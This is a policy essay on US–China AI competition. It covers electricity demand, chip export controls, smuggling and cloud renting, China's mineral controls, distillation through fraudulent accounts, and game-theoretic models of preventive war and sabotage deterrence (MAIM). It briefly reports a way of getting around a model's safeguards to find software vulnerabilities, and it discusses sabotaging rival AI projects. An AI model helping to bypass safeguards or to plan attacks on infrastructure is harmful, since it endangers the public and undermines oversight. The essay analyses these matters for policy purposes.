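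Data centres' total electricity use still grew 17 percent in 2025, partly because people gave AI harder tasks, which can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple question.

### How strong the feedback is

The physical part of the loop is very weak today. The IEA estimates that well-documented uses of AI could save 13 exajoules by 2035, or 3 percent of world energy consumption. Spread over about ten years, that is 0.3 percent a year, and only if companies overcome poor data, unconnected equipment and a shortage of skilled staff. By comparison, China's electricity consumption grows by about 5 percent a year through ordinary construction.

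AI also can't use all of the energy saved. A data centre in Virginia, for example, can't run on coal saved by a cement plant in India. The IEA expects economic growth from AI to raise the world's energy demand by 1 to 4 percent by 2035, which could use up the whole saving. That growth would still be a small gain for a state that wants more output.

Most of the gains would also spread to other countries. More than 30 plants around the world use AI software from Alcemy, a German company, to reduce the amount of the most energy-intensive ingredient in cement. Brookings' *Interwoven frontiers* similarly argues that a much more efficient way to train AI would be unlikely to stay a state secret for long.

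To test whether the feedback was getting stronger, researchers could compare similar power projects with and without AI tools, measuring the time from the first application to the first electricity. In factories, the best measure would be the hours of human work that go into each new robot, including hours at suppliers and mines. If those hours halved every year or two, and the world's stock of robots began to double in three or four years instead of eight, the feedback would be starting to work as the growth models assume. More robots or power stations wouldn't by themselves show this, because a country can get those by spending more.

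## Export controls, mineral controls and copying: leads under pressure

Even a slow feedback loop between AI and industry could keep a country ahead if its rivals couldn't get the same technology. Recent events provide partial evidence of whether a government can deny rivals technology. The United States has restricted China's access to AI chips since 2022, China has restricted exports of minerals that American factories need, and Chinese developers have matched American AI models within months.

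### What the American controls cover

The American controls cover finished chips, the memory that goes into them and the machines that make both. For finished chips, the Commerce Department uses a score called total processing performance, which is roughly the number of operations a chip can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. An H100 does about 2,000 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so it scores about 16,000. A data-centre chip that scores 4,800 or more needs a licence for export to China.

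The United States depends on its allies to restrict China's access to chipmaking machines. The Dutch government has never let ASML sell China its most advanced lithography machines. Chinese factories use older ones and print the finest layers in several passes, which takes longer and ruins more chips. If each pass spoiled 5 percent of the chips, four passes would spoil about 19 percent. The allies' rules are looser than the American ones. Business Standard's *US lawmakers push for tighter curbs on China's access to chipmaking tools* (2026) reports that leading members of Congress warned about gaps in early 2026. FDD's *Congress Targets Advanced Chip-Making Equipment To Stifle Chinese Progress in AI Race* (2026) describes a bill from April that would align Dutch and Japanese rules with the American ones.

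The rules have changed at least once in most years:

| Date | Change in American policy |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Restricts the fastest AI chips and the most advanced chipmaking equipment |
| October 2023 | Adds slower chips that Nvidia had designed to stay under the first limits, and chips for Chinese-owned companies abroad |
| December 2024 | Adds high-bandwidth memory |
| January 2025 | Limits chip sales to most of the world, a rule that the Trump administration dropped in May |
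| April 2025 | Requires a licence for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia made for China, then relents in July |
| January 2026 | Considers sales of Nvidia's H200 case by case |
| November 2026 | Restricts renting chips in other countries to Chinese companies |

### The reopening for the H200

Nvidia's H200 chip does arithmetic as fast as the H100 but has more and faster memory. President Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell it to approved Chinese customers. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) gives the conditions. Nvidia could send China at most half as many chips as it shipped to customers in the United States. The chips had to pass through the United States, where an independent laboratory tested them and they incurred a 25 percent tariff.

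The Washington think tank IFP (2026) estimated that the rule could allow exports of up to a million H200 chips to China, with four times the computing power of all the AI chips China could make that year. This implies Chinese production of about 250,000 H100 equivalents, less than a third of what Epoch AI later forecast for Huawei alone. Even if Epoch AI's forecast is right, a million H200s would still have roughly doubled China's supply of new chips.

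Very few of Nvidia's H200 AI chips had reached China by July 2026, when Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of US export controls, told Congress there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far" (The Standard, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). ByteDance and Tencent received some in August, but *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that each company had to keep most of its allowance outside mainland China.

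By then the Chinese government was the main obstacle to imports. CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* reports that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting import approval in November, while several large Chinese companies had received about 10,000 each. Chinese officials wanted companies to use foreign chips only for training and to run their models on Chinese ones.

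Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, then stopped shipping them without giving a reason, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). At $25,000 to $30,000 per chip, that is fewer than 100,000 chips. Two anonymous people put the number in Hong Kong at 600,000, which would be worth at least $15 billion, so either Nvidia hadn't yet recorded most of those chips as sales or the number was wrong.

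### How much computing power China has anyway

Estimates of China's computing capacity depend on whether they include smuggled and rented chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* leaves out both. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates the number of smuggled chips, and its median implies a national total of about 2 million H100 equivalents. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* compares two estimates, one based on chip counts and one on how much work Chinese AI companies seem to do. King's *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (2026) focuses on rented chips.

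| Estimate | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, ownership | Chips bought legally, including Huawei's | Just over 5% of the world's compute at the end of 2025 |
| Epoch AI, smuggling | The same plus smuggled chips | About 2 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025 |
| ChinaTalk, supply | Bought, smuggled and rented chips | About 2.7 million |
| ChinaTalk, demand | Computing that Chinese AI seems to need | About 2.8 million |
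| King | Chips that Chinese companies own | Less than 5% of the American total in 2026 |

ChinaTalk's two numbers agree closely, but the author of the second calls it partly guesswork and says both could be wrong.

Smuggling is the hardest part to measure. Indictments and news reports account for nearly 300,000 H100 equivalents, and Epoch AI assumes that a lot more went undetected. Epoch AI also checked trade records. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At about $40,000 per chip, the missing $3.2 billion would buy 80,000 chips, an eighth of the median estimate if they were all H100s. CNAS (2025) had earlier counted 132 advertisements for restricted chips on three Chinese websites. The sellers claimed to have around 100,000 H100s in total, though CNAS warned that such claims are unreliable.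 C4ADS (2026), a group that investigates illegal trade, found signs that Chinese universities were still acquiring restricted chips directly between July 2025 and January 2026.

Judging by prices, smugglers seem to fall far short of meeting demand. CNA reported that by the end of October 2026, a server with eight H200s cost more than $900,000 in mainland China, about three times as much as a year earlier. That is over $110,000 per chip, perhaps four times what Nvidia charged. Part of the increase may come from the worldwide shortage of AI chips, which has also raised the cost of renting older chips in the United States.

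Renting is easier than smuggling because no chip has to cross the Chinese border. The Carnegie Endowment describes a Shanghai start-up that trained AI on about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Indonesia. King estimates that even a modest share of American cloud capacity could already be adding more than 60 percent to China's compute. Renting seemed to be legal until recently. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that the 2023 rule banned exports to other countries "for" a Chinese company without saying whether that included renting. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became some of the largest importers of AI chips.

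BIS (2026), the bureau that administers the controls, issued a rule against this in November. Under the rule, a data centre anywhere in the world needs a licence for advanced American chips if it gives a Chinese company access to more than 12 million points of total processing performance. At 16,000 points per chip, the limit equals about 750 H100s, so the start-up in Indonesia would be far above it. The rule can also apply to chips a data centre already has, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that exporters also need licences to send advanced chips to Brazil and the four Asian countries, with an exception for American companies.

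Martin Lau, the president of Tencent, said the rule "sets everyone back in China" (The Indian Express, *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*). The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the rule could cost Nvidia $44 to $62 billion in data-centre revenue over the next year (The Vanguard USA, *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China*, 2026). If the forecast is roughly right, Chinese companies had been getting far more computing power from foreign data centres than from licensed imports. No one can yet tell how well BIS will enforce the rule.

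China's share of the world's compute has fallen under the controls, but it might have fallen without them, because American companies spend much more on data centres than Chinese ones. The high prices are better evidence of the controls' effect, because they show that Chinese companies want more chips than they can get. Since 2026, however, the Chinese government has caused part of that shortage.

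### Do the controls speed up Chinese chipmaking?

Critics argue that the export controls help Huawei by removing its strongest competitor from the Chinese market, which brings Huawei more customers and, through them, money and experience. CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* reports that Chinese companies have been switching to local suppliers partly because they fear more restrictions. It cites a forecast by the research company TrendForce that Chinese chips will take 50 percent of China's AI chip market in 2026.

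Chinese chipmakers' share of their home market can rise even if they don't make more chips. Suppose China makes 1 million AI chips a year and imports 3 million, so its own chips have a quarter of the market. If controls cut imports to 1 million and Chinese production stays the same, that share rises to half. Feith, who defends the controls in testimony for the Hudson Institute, says leaders of Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have publicly described a lack of advanced chips as their main constraint.

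Some advocates exaggerate in the other direction. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* claims that even a hundredfold increase in production by 2027 would leave Huawei with less than half of Nvidia's output. On Epoch AI's forecast for 2026, a hundredfold increase would give Huawei 88 million H100 equivalents, nearly four times what Nvidia makes this year. Huawei could not achieve such an increase, but the gap is smaller than CFR suggests.

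When the United States reopened sales of the H200 to China, Chinese officials limited imports and told companies to buy Chinese chips. This suggests that the controls weren't China's main reason for making its own chips, since relaxing them should then have weakened the effort. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) also points out that China adopted a national plan for semiconductors in 2014, eight years before the controls. Critics can answer that the controls gave China a reason to distrust American suppliers, and that a later offer couldn't restore its trust. Both arguments may be right, in that China would have tried to replace American chips anyway but might have moved more slowly without the controls.

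The disagreement is largely about timing. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that the controls target chips only as a means of limiting China's AI. Someone who expects AI to transform military power by 2030 can accept controls that leave Huawei stronger in 2035, but they look much worse to someone who expects the contest to last decades.

### China's controls on minerals

China has chokepoints too, including rare earths, a group of 17 metals with similar chemistry. They aren't especially rare, but separating them takes hundreds of repeated chemical steps and produces a lot of toxic waste, and most countries left the work to China. Two of them, dysprosium and terbium, help magnets in motors and missiles keep their strength when hot. In 2023 China processed 99 percent of the world's heavy rare earths, which include these two, according to ARI's *The Weakest Link*. ARI adds that wind turbines,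 data-centre cooling and some computer components also need rare earths.

China has used mineral controls in response to American chip controls. In December 2024, the United States restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory to China. The next day, China banned sales to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which manufacturers use in chips and weapons. Some of these minerals still reached the United States, much as restricted chips still reach China. American companies were soon importing unusual amounts of antimony from Thailand and Mexico.

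China's export licences for rare earths worked better. China began requiring them for seven elements in April 2025, after Trump raised tariffs. Many manufacturers kept only small stocks of rare-earth magnets, and in May Ford closed its Chicago factory for a week because it had run short of them. The United States retaliated by restricting exports of chip-design software and jet engine parts, and in June both governments agreed to ease their restrictions.

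In October 2025, China announced controls on five more elements and, for the first time, on foreign products that contain Chinese rare earths. Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) notes that the rule on foreign products copied a method the United States had long used with chips. Within weeks, Trump and Xi Jinping made a deal. China paused the October controls for a year, and the United States lowered some tariffs and suspended a new rule that extended its trade blacklist to companies at least half owned by those already on it.

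This is the best recent example of a government using a chokepoint to get something it wanted. But American tariffs were also pushing China towards a deal, and both sides made concessions, so the mineral controls may not fully explain the outcome. It is also unclear whether they influenced Trump's decision on the H200 a few weeks later, since Nvidia had also been lobbying for months.

China has kept the option of tightening its mineral controls. In November 2026 it extended its pause on some rare earth controls, but only until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*. The licence requirements from April 2025 still apply. On 24 November, a week after the American rule on renting chips, China also extended its pause on the gallium ban until 27 January. It still forbids gallium sales to the American military (VOA's *China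 extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026)). China had promised countermeasures to the American rule but didn't immediately use its strongest one.

Each use of a chokepoint gives customers a reason to find another supplier. China cut rare-earth exports to Japan during a dispute in 2010, and Japan responded by financing an Australian mining company. Over the next decade, Japan reduced its dependence on China from about 90 to about 60 percent. In 2025 the American Defense Department bought a stake in the company that owns the main American rare-earth mine and guaranteed it a minimum price for ten years. American export controls should last longer than China's mineral controls, because building a refinery takes a few years, much less than China is likely to need to make its own advanced lithography machines. But China's controls do damage sooner, since a shortage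 of rare-earth magnets can stop a factory within weeks, while the AI chips that China already has go on working for years.

American power projects also depend on Chinese equipment. China makes more than three quarters of the world's lithium-ion batteries and an even larger share of the type that grids use, and it dominates every stage of solar manufacturing. Its paused controls include some battery technology. The United States also buys transformers from China, but Mexico and South Korea supply them too. China hasn't yet tried to stop selling the United States finished panels, transformers or batteries, so the effect can only be estimated. If a quarter of the equipment for new American power came from China, losing it could slow the growth of supply by about a quarter until other suppliers expanded. An embargo would do the most damage while the United States was trying to build quickly.

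### Open weights and distillation

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers set during training, so anyone with enough chips can use it. A rival can download the weights and retrain the model for its own purposes, without having to replicate it. Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, publish many of the best open-weight models.

American developers keep the weights of their best models secret and sell access to the answers. A rival can still learn from the answers through distillation, which means training one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher). The rival sends the teacher a large number of questions, saves the replies, and adjusts the student until it gives similar ones. In the original version of the method, the student learns from the teacher's probabilities for each possible next word:

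loss = −Σ p(w) × log q(w)

Here p(w) is the probability the teacher gives to word w, and q(w) is the student's. Suppose the teacher gives "river" 70 percent and "stream" 30 percent. A student that gives each word 50 percent has a loss of 0.69, using natural logarithms. The loss reaches its minimum, 0.61, when the student also gives them 70 and 30 percent. Paying customers usually see only the chosen words, not the probabilities, so they need more replies to get the same information.

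Anthropic said in February 2026 that three Chinese developers had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to obtain more than 16 million replies from its Claude models. Anthropic competes with these companies and favours stricter chip controls, but only it can see its own records. According to ARI, the first stage of training needs trillions of words or parts of words, far more than anyone could collect this way, while the later stages, which teach a model to follow instructions and solve problems, need only millions of good examples. Distillation can therefore replace much of the expensive human work in the later stages, but a developer that uses it still needs chips for the first stage.

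Many of the chips that Chinese AI developers use may be American. The Indian Express reports on a study that found numerical patterns in the published weights of leading Chinese models. The patterns suggest that developers trained the models on Blackwell chips, which the United States doesn't allow Nvidia to sell to China. If so, the small gap between Chinese and American models is partly due to smuggled and rented American chips, and it doesn't show how well Chinese developers would do with Chinese chips alone.

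### How far behind the copies are

Researchers measure how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones by how long they take to match a score first reached by the best closed model. Epoch AI put this lag at about four months in 2026, using an index that combines many tests. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models, found a lag of four to seven months on cybersecurity tasks. *The Great AI Game* (Späth, 2026) compares the pattern to a rubber band that keeps pulling open models back towards the frontier. Späth considers this especially important for smaller states, which can get good AI without developing their own.

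The real gap may be larger. Developers can train their models for well-known tests, which makes them look better than they are in ordinary work. The comparisons also cover only released models, while a leading company may have a better one that it uses only internally. The lag for open models is also an imperfect measure of China's lag, since other countries publish open models and some Chinese ones are closed.

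A country can be a few months behind in models but years behind in compute. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. If China has a twentieth of American compute, as King's figure for owned chips implies, it is more than three years behind at that rate. It could have equally good models and still run far fewer copies of them.

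Deployment can also lag for the organisational reasons that Horowitz and Ding describe. But a country with less compute could still lead in deployment if it used its chips on more valuable work. There is no widely accepted measure of this, and counts of users or downloads are poor substitutes.

### An export control on a model

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreigner access to its Fable and Mythos models. This was the first known time the American government had applied an export control to AI models. The order covered foreigners anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic responded by switching the models off for all customers, including Americans.

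Anthropic said officials were worried about a way to get around Fable 5's safeguards and use the model to find software vulnerabilities, a problem the company called narrow (Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*). Competition with China was apparently not the immediate reason for the order. The department withdrew it on 30 June, after 18 days (Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026).

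So a government can cut off foreign users of a closed model almost at once, which it can't do with chips that have already left the country. American customers lost access to the models too, though a company with time to prepare could avoid this by checking its users' nationality. The ban was too short to show whether it would slow a rival. It also couldn't have stopped rivals from using replies they had already collected, and a government can't recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it.

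### What is easiest to copy

| What a rival wants | How it can get it | Rough delay | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas | Published research, new employees, spying | Weeks to two years | Secrecy |
| AI models | Downloading, distillation, theft | None for an open or stolen model, 4 to 7 months to match a closed one | Chips and data |
| Foreign chips | Buying, smuggling, renting | Months | Export controls and price |
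| Its own advanced chips | Building factories and the machines for them | Ten years or more | Lithography, memory and experience |
| Power stations | Buying equipment and building | 2 to 11 years | Permits and waits for equipment |
| Working industries | Licences, trained staff, years of production | Ten years to several decades | Suppliers, skills and scale |

The delays for ideas, power stations and industries are rough ranges from the cases in earlier sections, and a desperate government might shorten them. Ideas can spread quickly even without spying. For example, DeepSeek released its first full reasoning model only four months after OpenAI's o1.

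The United States leads in ideas and models, which are easy to copy, and in advanced chips, which are very hard to make. China leads in building power stations and in most kinds of manufacturing, which are also slow to copy. If AI spread quickly to both countries, China would keep its advantage in manufacturing, and the United States would need to protect its lead in chips or rebuild much of its industry.

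A long delay matters most when the thing a rival is copying grows fast. If compute doubles every nine months, a two-year lag means the leader has more than six times as much. If electricity supply grows 5 percent a year, the same lag means the leader has only about 10 percent more. Advanced chips are slow to copy and their supply is currently growing fast, so they are the best candidate for a lead that is both lasting and important. Factories would also be a candidate if robots could build more of them quickly enough.

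## Would rivals let a lead grow? Bargaining models, sabotage and war games

A rival that can't copy the leader's technology in time could still try to destroy it. No state is known to have attacked another to stop it from developing advanced AI, so the evidence comes from theories of why states go to war, attacks on power grids and data centres in wars fought for other reasons, and war games in which people play the governments.

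### Why a future shift in power can cause a war now

War is puzzling if both sides are rational, because it destroys part of what they are fighting over. Two states that knew how a war would probably end could divide the disputed territory or influence accordingly and avoid the destruction. *Rationalist explanations for war* (Fearon, 1995) gives two main reasons why they might fail to reach such a deal.

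One reason bargaining can fail is that states hide or exaggerate their strength. In 1904 Russian leaders were almost certain that they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff gave his own side an even chance if it attacked at once. Japan couldn't correct the Russians without endangering its war plans, and the Russians would have had no reason to believe Japan. A state with a secret AI capability would have the same difficulty.

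The other reason is that nobody can force a state to keep a bargain once it has become stronger. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on LessWrong, considers this the greater danger in the period before one state develops superintelligence. In a simple version of Fearon's model, two states dispute something worth 1 a year, and whoever wins a war keeps all of it for ever. A state that expects to become weaker attacks now if

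p₁/(1 − d) − c > 1 + d × [p₂/(1 − d) − c]

- p₁ and p₂ are its chances of winning a war this year and from next year on.
- d is how much it values next year's benefits compared with this year's. If d is 0.9, keeping everything for ever is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on, which adds up to 10, or 1/(1 − d).
- c is what a war would cost it, in the same units.

The left side is the value of attacking now. On the right, 1 is everything in dispute, the most the rising state could offer this year. The part in brackets is what the declining state can expect from next year on. By then the rising state will demand so much that peace is worth no more to the declining state than a war at the new odds. The value in brackets can't fall below zero, because the rising state can't take more than everything.

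Suppose d is 0.9, c is 1 and the declining state has a 0.5 chance of winning today. Attacking now is worth 5 − 1 = 4. If its chance of winning is about to fall to 0.1, waiting is worth 1 + 0.9 × (1 − 1) = 1, so it attacks. If its chance will only fall to 0.45, waiting is worth 1 + 0.9 × (4.5 − 1) = 4.15, so it waits.

When the chance falls to 0.1, both states would still do better by agreeing to split the benefits equally for ever. But the rising state can't make that promise binding, since next year it will be able to take nearly everything. Fearon points out that the declining state attacks because it fears the peace it would have to accept later, even if it doesn't expect an invasion. This is a serious problem for the deal Aschenbrenner hopes for, in which the United States promises to stay out of China's affairs. China would have to believe that the United States would keep its promise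 even after China had lost any means of enforcing it.

The threat of nuclear retaliation raises c. In this example, raising c from 1 to 3 hardly changes the decision, because it also increases the losses from fighting later, which lets the rising state demand more. But once c reaches 4, attacking is never worthwhile, no matter how weak the declining state expects to become. A nuclear war could easily push c above 4. The declining state's own nuclear weapons also help keep the peace, because the rising state can't take everything as long as enough of those weapons would survive an attack. A rival should therefore worry most about AI that could find or disable its nuclear weapons.

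The speed of the shift matters as much as its size. In this model, if the declining state's chance of winning fell from 50 to 10 percent over ten years, by 4 points a year, it would never have a reason to attack, because it would lose too little in any one year. Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) shows that large, rapid shifts in power cause several kinds of war that had seemed unrelated. In his version, war permanently destroys part of what the states are fighting over. If it destroys a fifth, a patient state attacks only if it expects its chance of winning to fall by more than 25 points in one step. If it destroys half, no shift is large enough to make the state attack.

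Rivals should therefore have little reason to attack over a lead in power stations, which grows over years, but an intelligence explosion that takes months would give them a strong reason. Anyone who expects AI to produce a fast and decisive lead should also expect rivals to try harder to stop it.

A large advantage from striking first can have a similar effect. Suppose each side would win 70 percent of the time if it attacked first and 30 percent if it waited, and a war would inflict losses on each side worth 15 percent of what they are fighting over. The 40-point gain from attacking first is larger than the combined losses of 30 points, so no division of the benefits would keep both sides from attacking. Cyberweapons that work only once, by surprise, could create such an advantage. Fearon doubts that a first-strike advantage alone has often caused wars, since the European powers of 1914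 had lived at peace for years with the same weapons. He thinks it more often makes other disputes harder to settle.

Powell describes another cause of war that doesn't require any shift in power. A state that must arm itself forever to deter an enemy may decide that fighting a war to eliminate the enemy would be cheaper. With d at 0.9, spending 0.1 a year forever costs as much as a single war costing 1. An endless and expensive AI arms race could therefore become dangerous even if neither side was pulling ahead.

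### How often states act on this fear

The historian A. J. P. Taylor probably overstated the case when he claimed that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 started as a preventive war. Fearon thinks that fear of Russia's growing army made German leaders more willing to risk war in 1914 but didn't cause the war by itself. Truman's government rejected preventive war in the 1940s, although it was about to lose its atomic monopoly.

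A rising state can also reduce its rivals' fear by giving up part of its new strength. In earlier centuries, European states that gained territory sometimes let others gain some too. Similarly, a state leading in AI could share advanced models, limit the size of its own computing clusters, or let a rival buy more chips, which would reverse the American export controls. All of these measures would shrink its lead, so it may have to choose between keeping its whole advantage and making its rivals feel safe enough not to attack it.

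### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

A state that fears a rival's AI could try to sabotage it rather than start a full war. In 2025, Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang proposed that states deter one another from dangerous AI projects by threatening to sabotage them. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

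"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that any great power would see a rival's superintelligence as a threat to its survival, whether the rival controlled it or lost control of it, and would therefore try to disable the project before it was finished. The paper presents this as what states are likely to do anyway and proposes ways to make it less chaotic. Governments would tell each other which activities they would not tolerate, and would start with small covert attacks before moving to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, missiles. They would also build data centres away from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and eventually let each other's inspectors in.

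Nuclear deterrence threatens punishment after an attack, whereas MAIM threatens to stop a project before it succeeds. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) compares MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran from building a nuclear weapon. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists another precedent, the Allied sabotage of Germany's nuclear programme in the Second World War. Neither Iran nor Germany had nuclear weapons to strike back with, so sabotage against the United States or China would be much riskier.

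### Could rivals see a breakthrough coming?

States can count another country's chips and data centres from satellite photographs and trade records, but these sources don't reveal better algorithms. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (Jason Ross Arnold, AI Frontiers, 2025) gives the example of DeepSeek's R1 model, which reportedly surprised senior American officials in January 2025 even though the United States had been watching Chinese AI for years. A government could also wrongly infer a threat and attack a rival that was only buying chips for an ordinary cloud service.

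When the stakes are high enough, weak evidence can justify an attack. If a state thinks domination by a rival would be twenty times as bad as the consequences of sabotaging that rival, then sabotage that would work is worthwhile whenever the chance of domination is above 5 percent. Few intelligence agencies could rule out a 5 percent chance. Spying for better evidence may not reduce tensions, because an agent who can see how close a laboratory is to superintelligence can probably also steal its work.

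Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor information makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without their proposal. They also expect the decisive phase to take months to years, which would give rivals time to notice. This is a reasonable defence of having some agreed procedure, but it doesn't show that the procedure would work. If the decisive phase took days or weeks, it might be over before a government had decided what to do.

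### Where would governments draw the line?

Hendrycks has suggested that the forbidden activity should be fully automated AI research, with thousands of AI systems developing their successors without people. *Refining MAIM* (2025), by MIRI, a research institute that favours stopping the development of superintelligence, objects that this is about as late as a rival could react. A company could also approach the line gradually, letting AI do a little more of the research each month, so that no single month's change seemed to justify an attack. Even developers can't predict exactly what a new model will be able to do, and they often improve it after training. MIRI would rather draw the line much earlier, at making advanced chips or gathering large numbers of them in data centres, which outsiders can observe more easily.

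Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence can work without a precise line. American generals have indicated, without specifying a threshold, that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and nobody has taken down the American grid. But a vague threat is harder to apply to the automation of research, which happens gradually inside a company, than to a grid shutdown, which is obvious and happens at a definite time. Their better argument is that small attacks could serve as warnings and give the other side time to negotiate.

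### Would sabotage stop a determined state?

An attacker can corrupt a training run, but the developer can resume from an earlier saved copy. MIRI notes that even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of the machines it could have reached. AI chips are also spread over many sites with different owners and equipment, so one piece of malware is unlikely to disable most of them.

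In a related objection, analysts at the research organisation RAND argue that a state loses the project whether it gives up superintelligence to avoid sabotage or goes ahead and is sabotaged. Suppose superintelligence is worth 100 to a state and the project costs 10. Even if sabotage would succeed 80 percent of the time, the state can expect to gain 20 − 10 = 10 by trying. Its rivals would have to succeed more than 90 percent of the time to deter it by sabotage alone.

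Hendrycks and Khoja say the threat would still slow the project, because the state would have to spend heavily on protecting it. If protection raised the cost to 25, the state would expect to lose 5. But protection would presumably also make sabotage less likely to succeed. If the success rate of sabotage fell from 80 to 60 percent, the state would expect to gain 40 − 25 = 15 and would again do better by trying. Deterrence would then require a threat to something other than the AI project.

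According to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, deterrence would depend on threatening missile strikes, which would be dangerously unstable. Good security may therefore carry a risk that Aschenbrenner's argument leaves out. The secrecy he wants for American laboratories would also make it harder for China to see what they were doing or to slow them down covertly, so China would have to choose between accepting the lead and attacking openly.

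Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, therefore suggests that people who want the threat of sabotage to keep the peace should oppose the highest level of cybersecurity for AI laboratories. That seems a lot to ask of a government that must also protect the laboratories from terrorists and criminals. Weaker security would also make it easier for rivals to steal the models.

Delaney estimates a 70 percent chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. If China does expect this, he gives a 60 percent chance that it will carry out attacks that delay American AI by at least six months, and then a 60 percent chance that the United States will back down. He multiplies these to get about 25 percent, which he describes as the chance that China's threats or attacks will slow AI by at least six months. By his own definitions,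 though, the second step already includes the delay, so the chance of a six-month delay should be at least 42 percent (0.7 × 0.6). The 25 percent is the chance that the United States also backs down. All three inputs are personal guesses, and lowering each by ten points would reduce the final figure to 15 percent.

Other countries might also act. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that Russia, which has little hope of competing in AI, might prefer preventive war if it could neither steal the best models nor disrupt them. An agreement between the United States and China alone wouldn't remove that danger.

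### What attacks have done to power grids

Ukraine has suffered more attacks on its electricity supply than any other country in recent years. Damage from hacking was much easier to repair than damage from missiles.

| Attack in Ukraine | Effect | Time to recover |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack, December 2015 | About 225,000 customers lost power | 1 to 6 hours |
| Cyberattack, December 2016 | Part of Kyiv lost power | About an hour |
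| Missiles, 23 November 2022 | Most of the country lost power and its nuclear plants disconnected | Days for most customers |
| Missiles and drones, spring 2024 | About 9 GW of generating capacity lost | Months to years |

After the 2015 cyberattack on Ukraine's grid, engineers restored power by driving to the substations and switching it back on by hand, although the control systems took much longer to repair. Strikes on power stations did far more lasting harm. In the spring of 2024, Ukraine lost generating capacity equal to about half of its peak demand the previous winter. Even so, it kept much of its grid running through years of attacks, with help from repair crews, imported electricity and spare equipment from abroad.

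The American grid is also vulnerable. Krejsa writes in *Securing the Race for AI, Powering the Race for the Future* that Chinese hackers have already entered American electricity systems to prepare to disrupt them during a conflict, and that only 10 to 20 percent of the system is under federal cybersecurity oversight. He calls the grid "the strategic chokepoint" in the AI race. Ukraine's experience suggests that hackers alone would cause short interruptions, unless they destroyed equipment. Physical damage to large transformers would be much worse, because American buyers already wait four or five years for new ones.

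Krejsa recommends more batteries, local generation and software that can isolate a fault before it spreads. Data centres with their own generators would also be harder to shut down through the public grid. But many of the batteries and other components would come from China, the country the United States most needs protection against.

### What attacks have done to data centres

On 1 March 2026, during its war with the United States and Israel, Iran attacked two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and drone debris damaged another in Bahrain. Clancy and Naugle (2026) report in *AI Sovereignty* that the attacks caused outages in the region, but they don't report how long the repairs took. Iran later threatened to destroy the $30 billion Stargate UAE site but didn't.

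The attacks show that fairly cheap drones can hit very expensive computing sites, but not that a state could stop a rival's AI this way. Iran hit a few sites close to its own territory, while most American computing capacity is thousands of kilometres from any enemy and spread over a large country.

A rough calculation shows how much an attacker would have to destroy. If American compute grows about 3.3-fold a year, as the world's has since 2022, then

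delay in years = log(1 ÷ share that survives) ÷ log(3.3)

| Share of American AI compute destroyed | Delay in total compute |
|---|---|
| 10% | About 1 month |
| 25% | About 3 months |
| 45% | About 6 months |
| 86% | About 20 months |

Colossus 2, the world's largest data centre, has less than a tenth of American AI compute, so destroying it would set the national total back by about a month. China would have to destroy nearly half of American AI compute to cause Delaney's six-month delay, and about six sevenths to bring the United States down to China's level.

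These estimates of the delay could be too low or too high. A developer that lost the one site where it was training its newest model might lose many months, even if the country as a whole lost little. A war that also stopped chip production in Taiwan would make the delay much longer, because the United States couldn't replace the lost chips. But the government could shorten the delay by giving the surviving chips to the most important projects and leaving less for chatbots and video generators.

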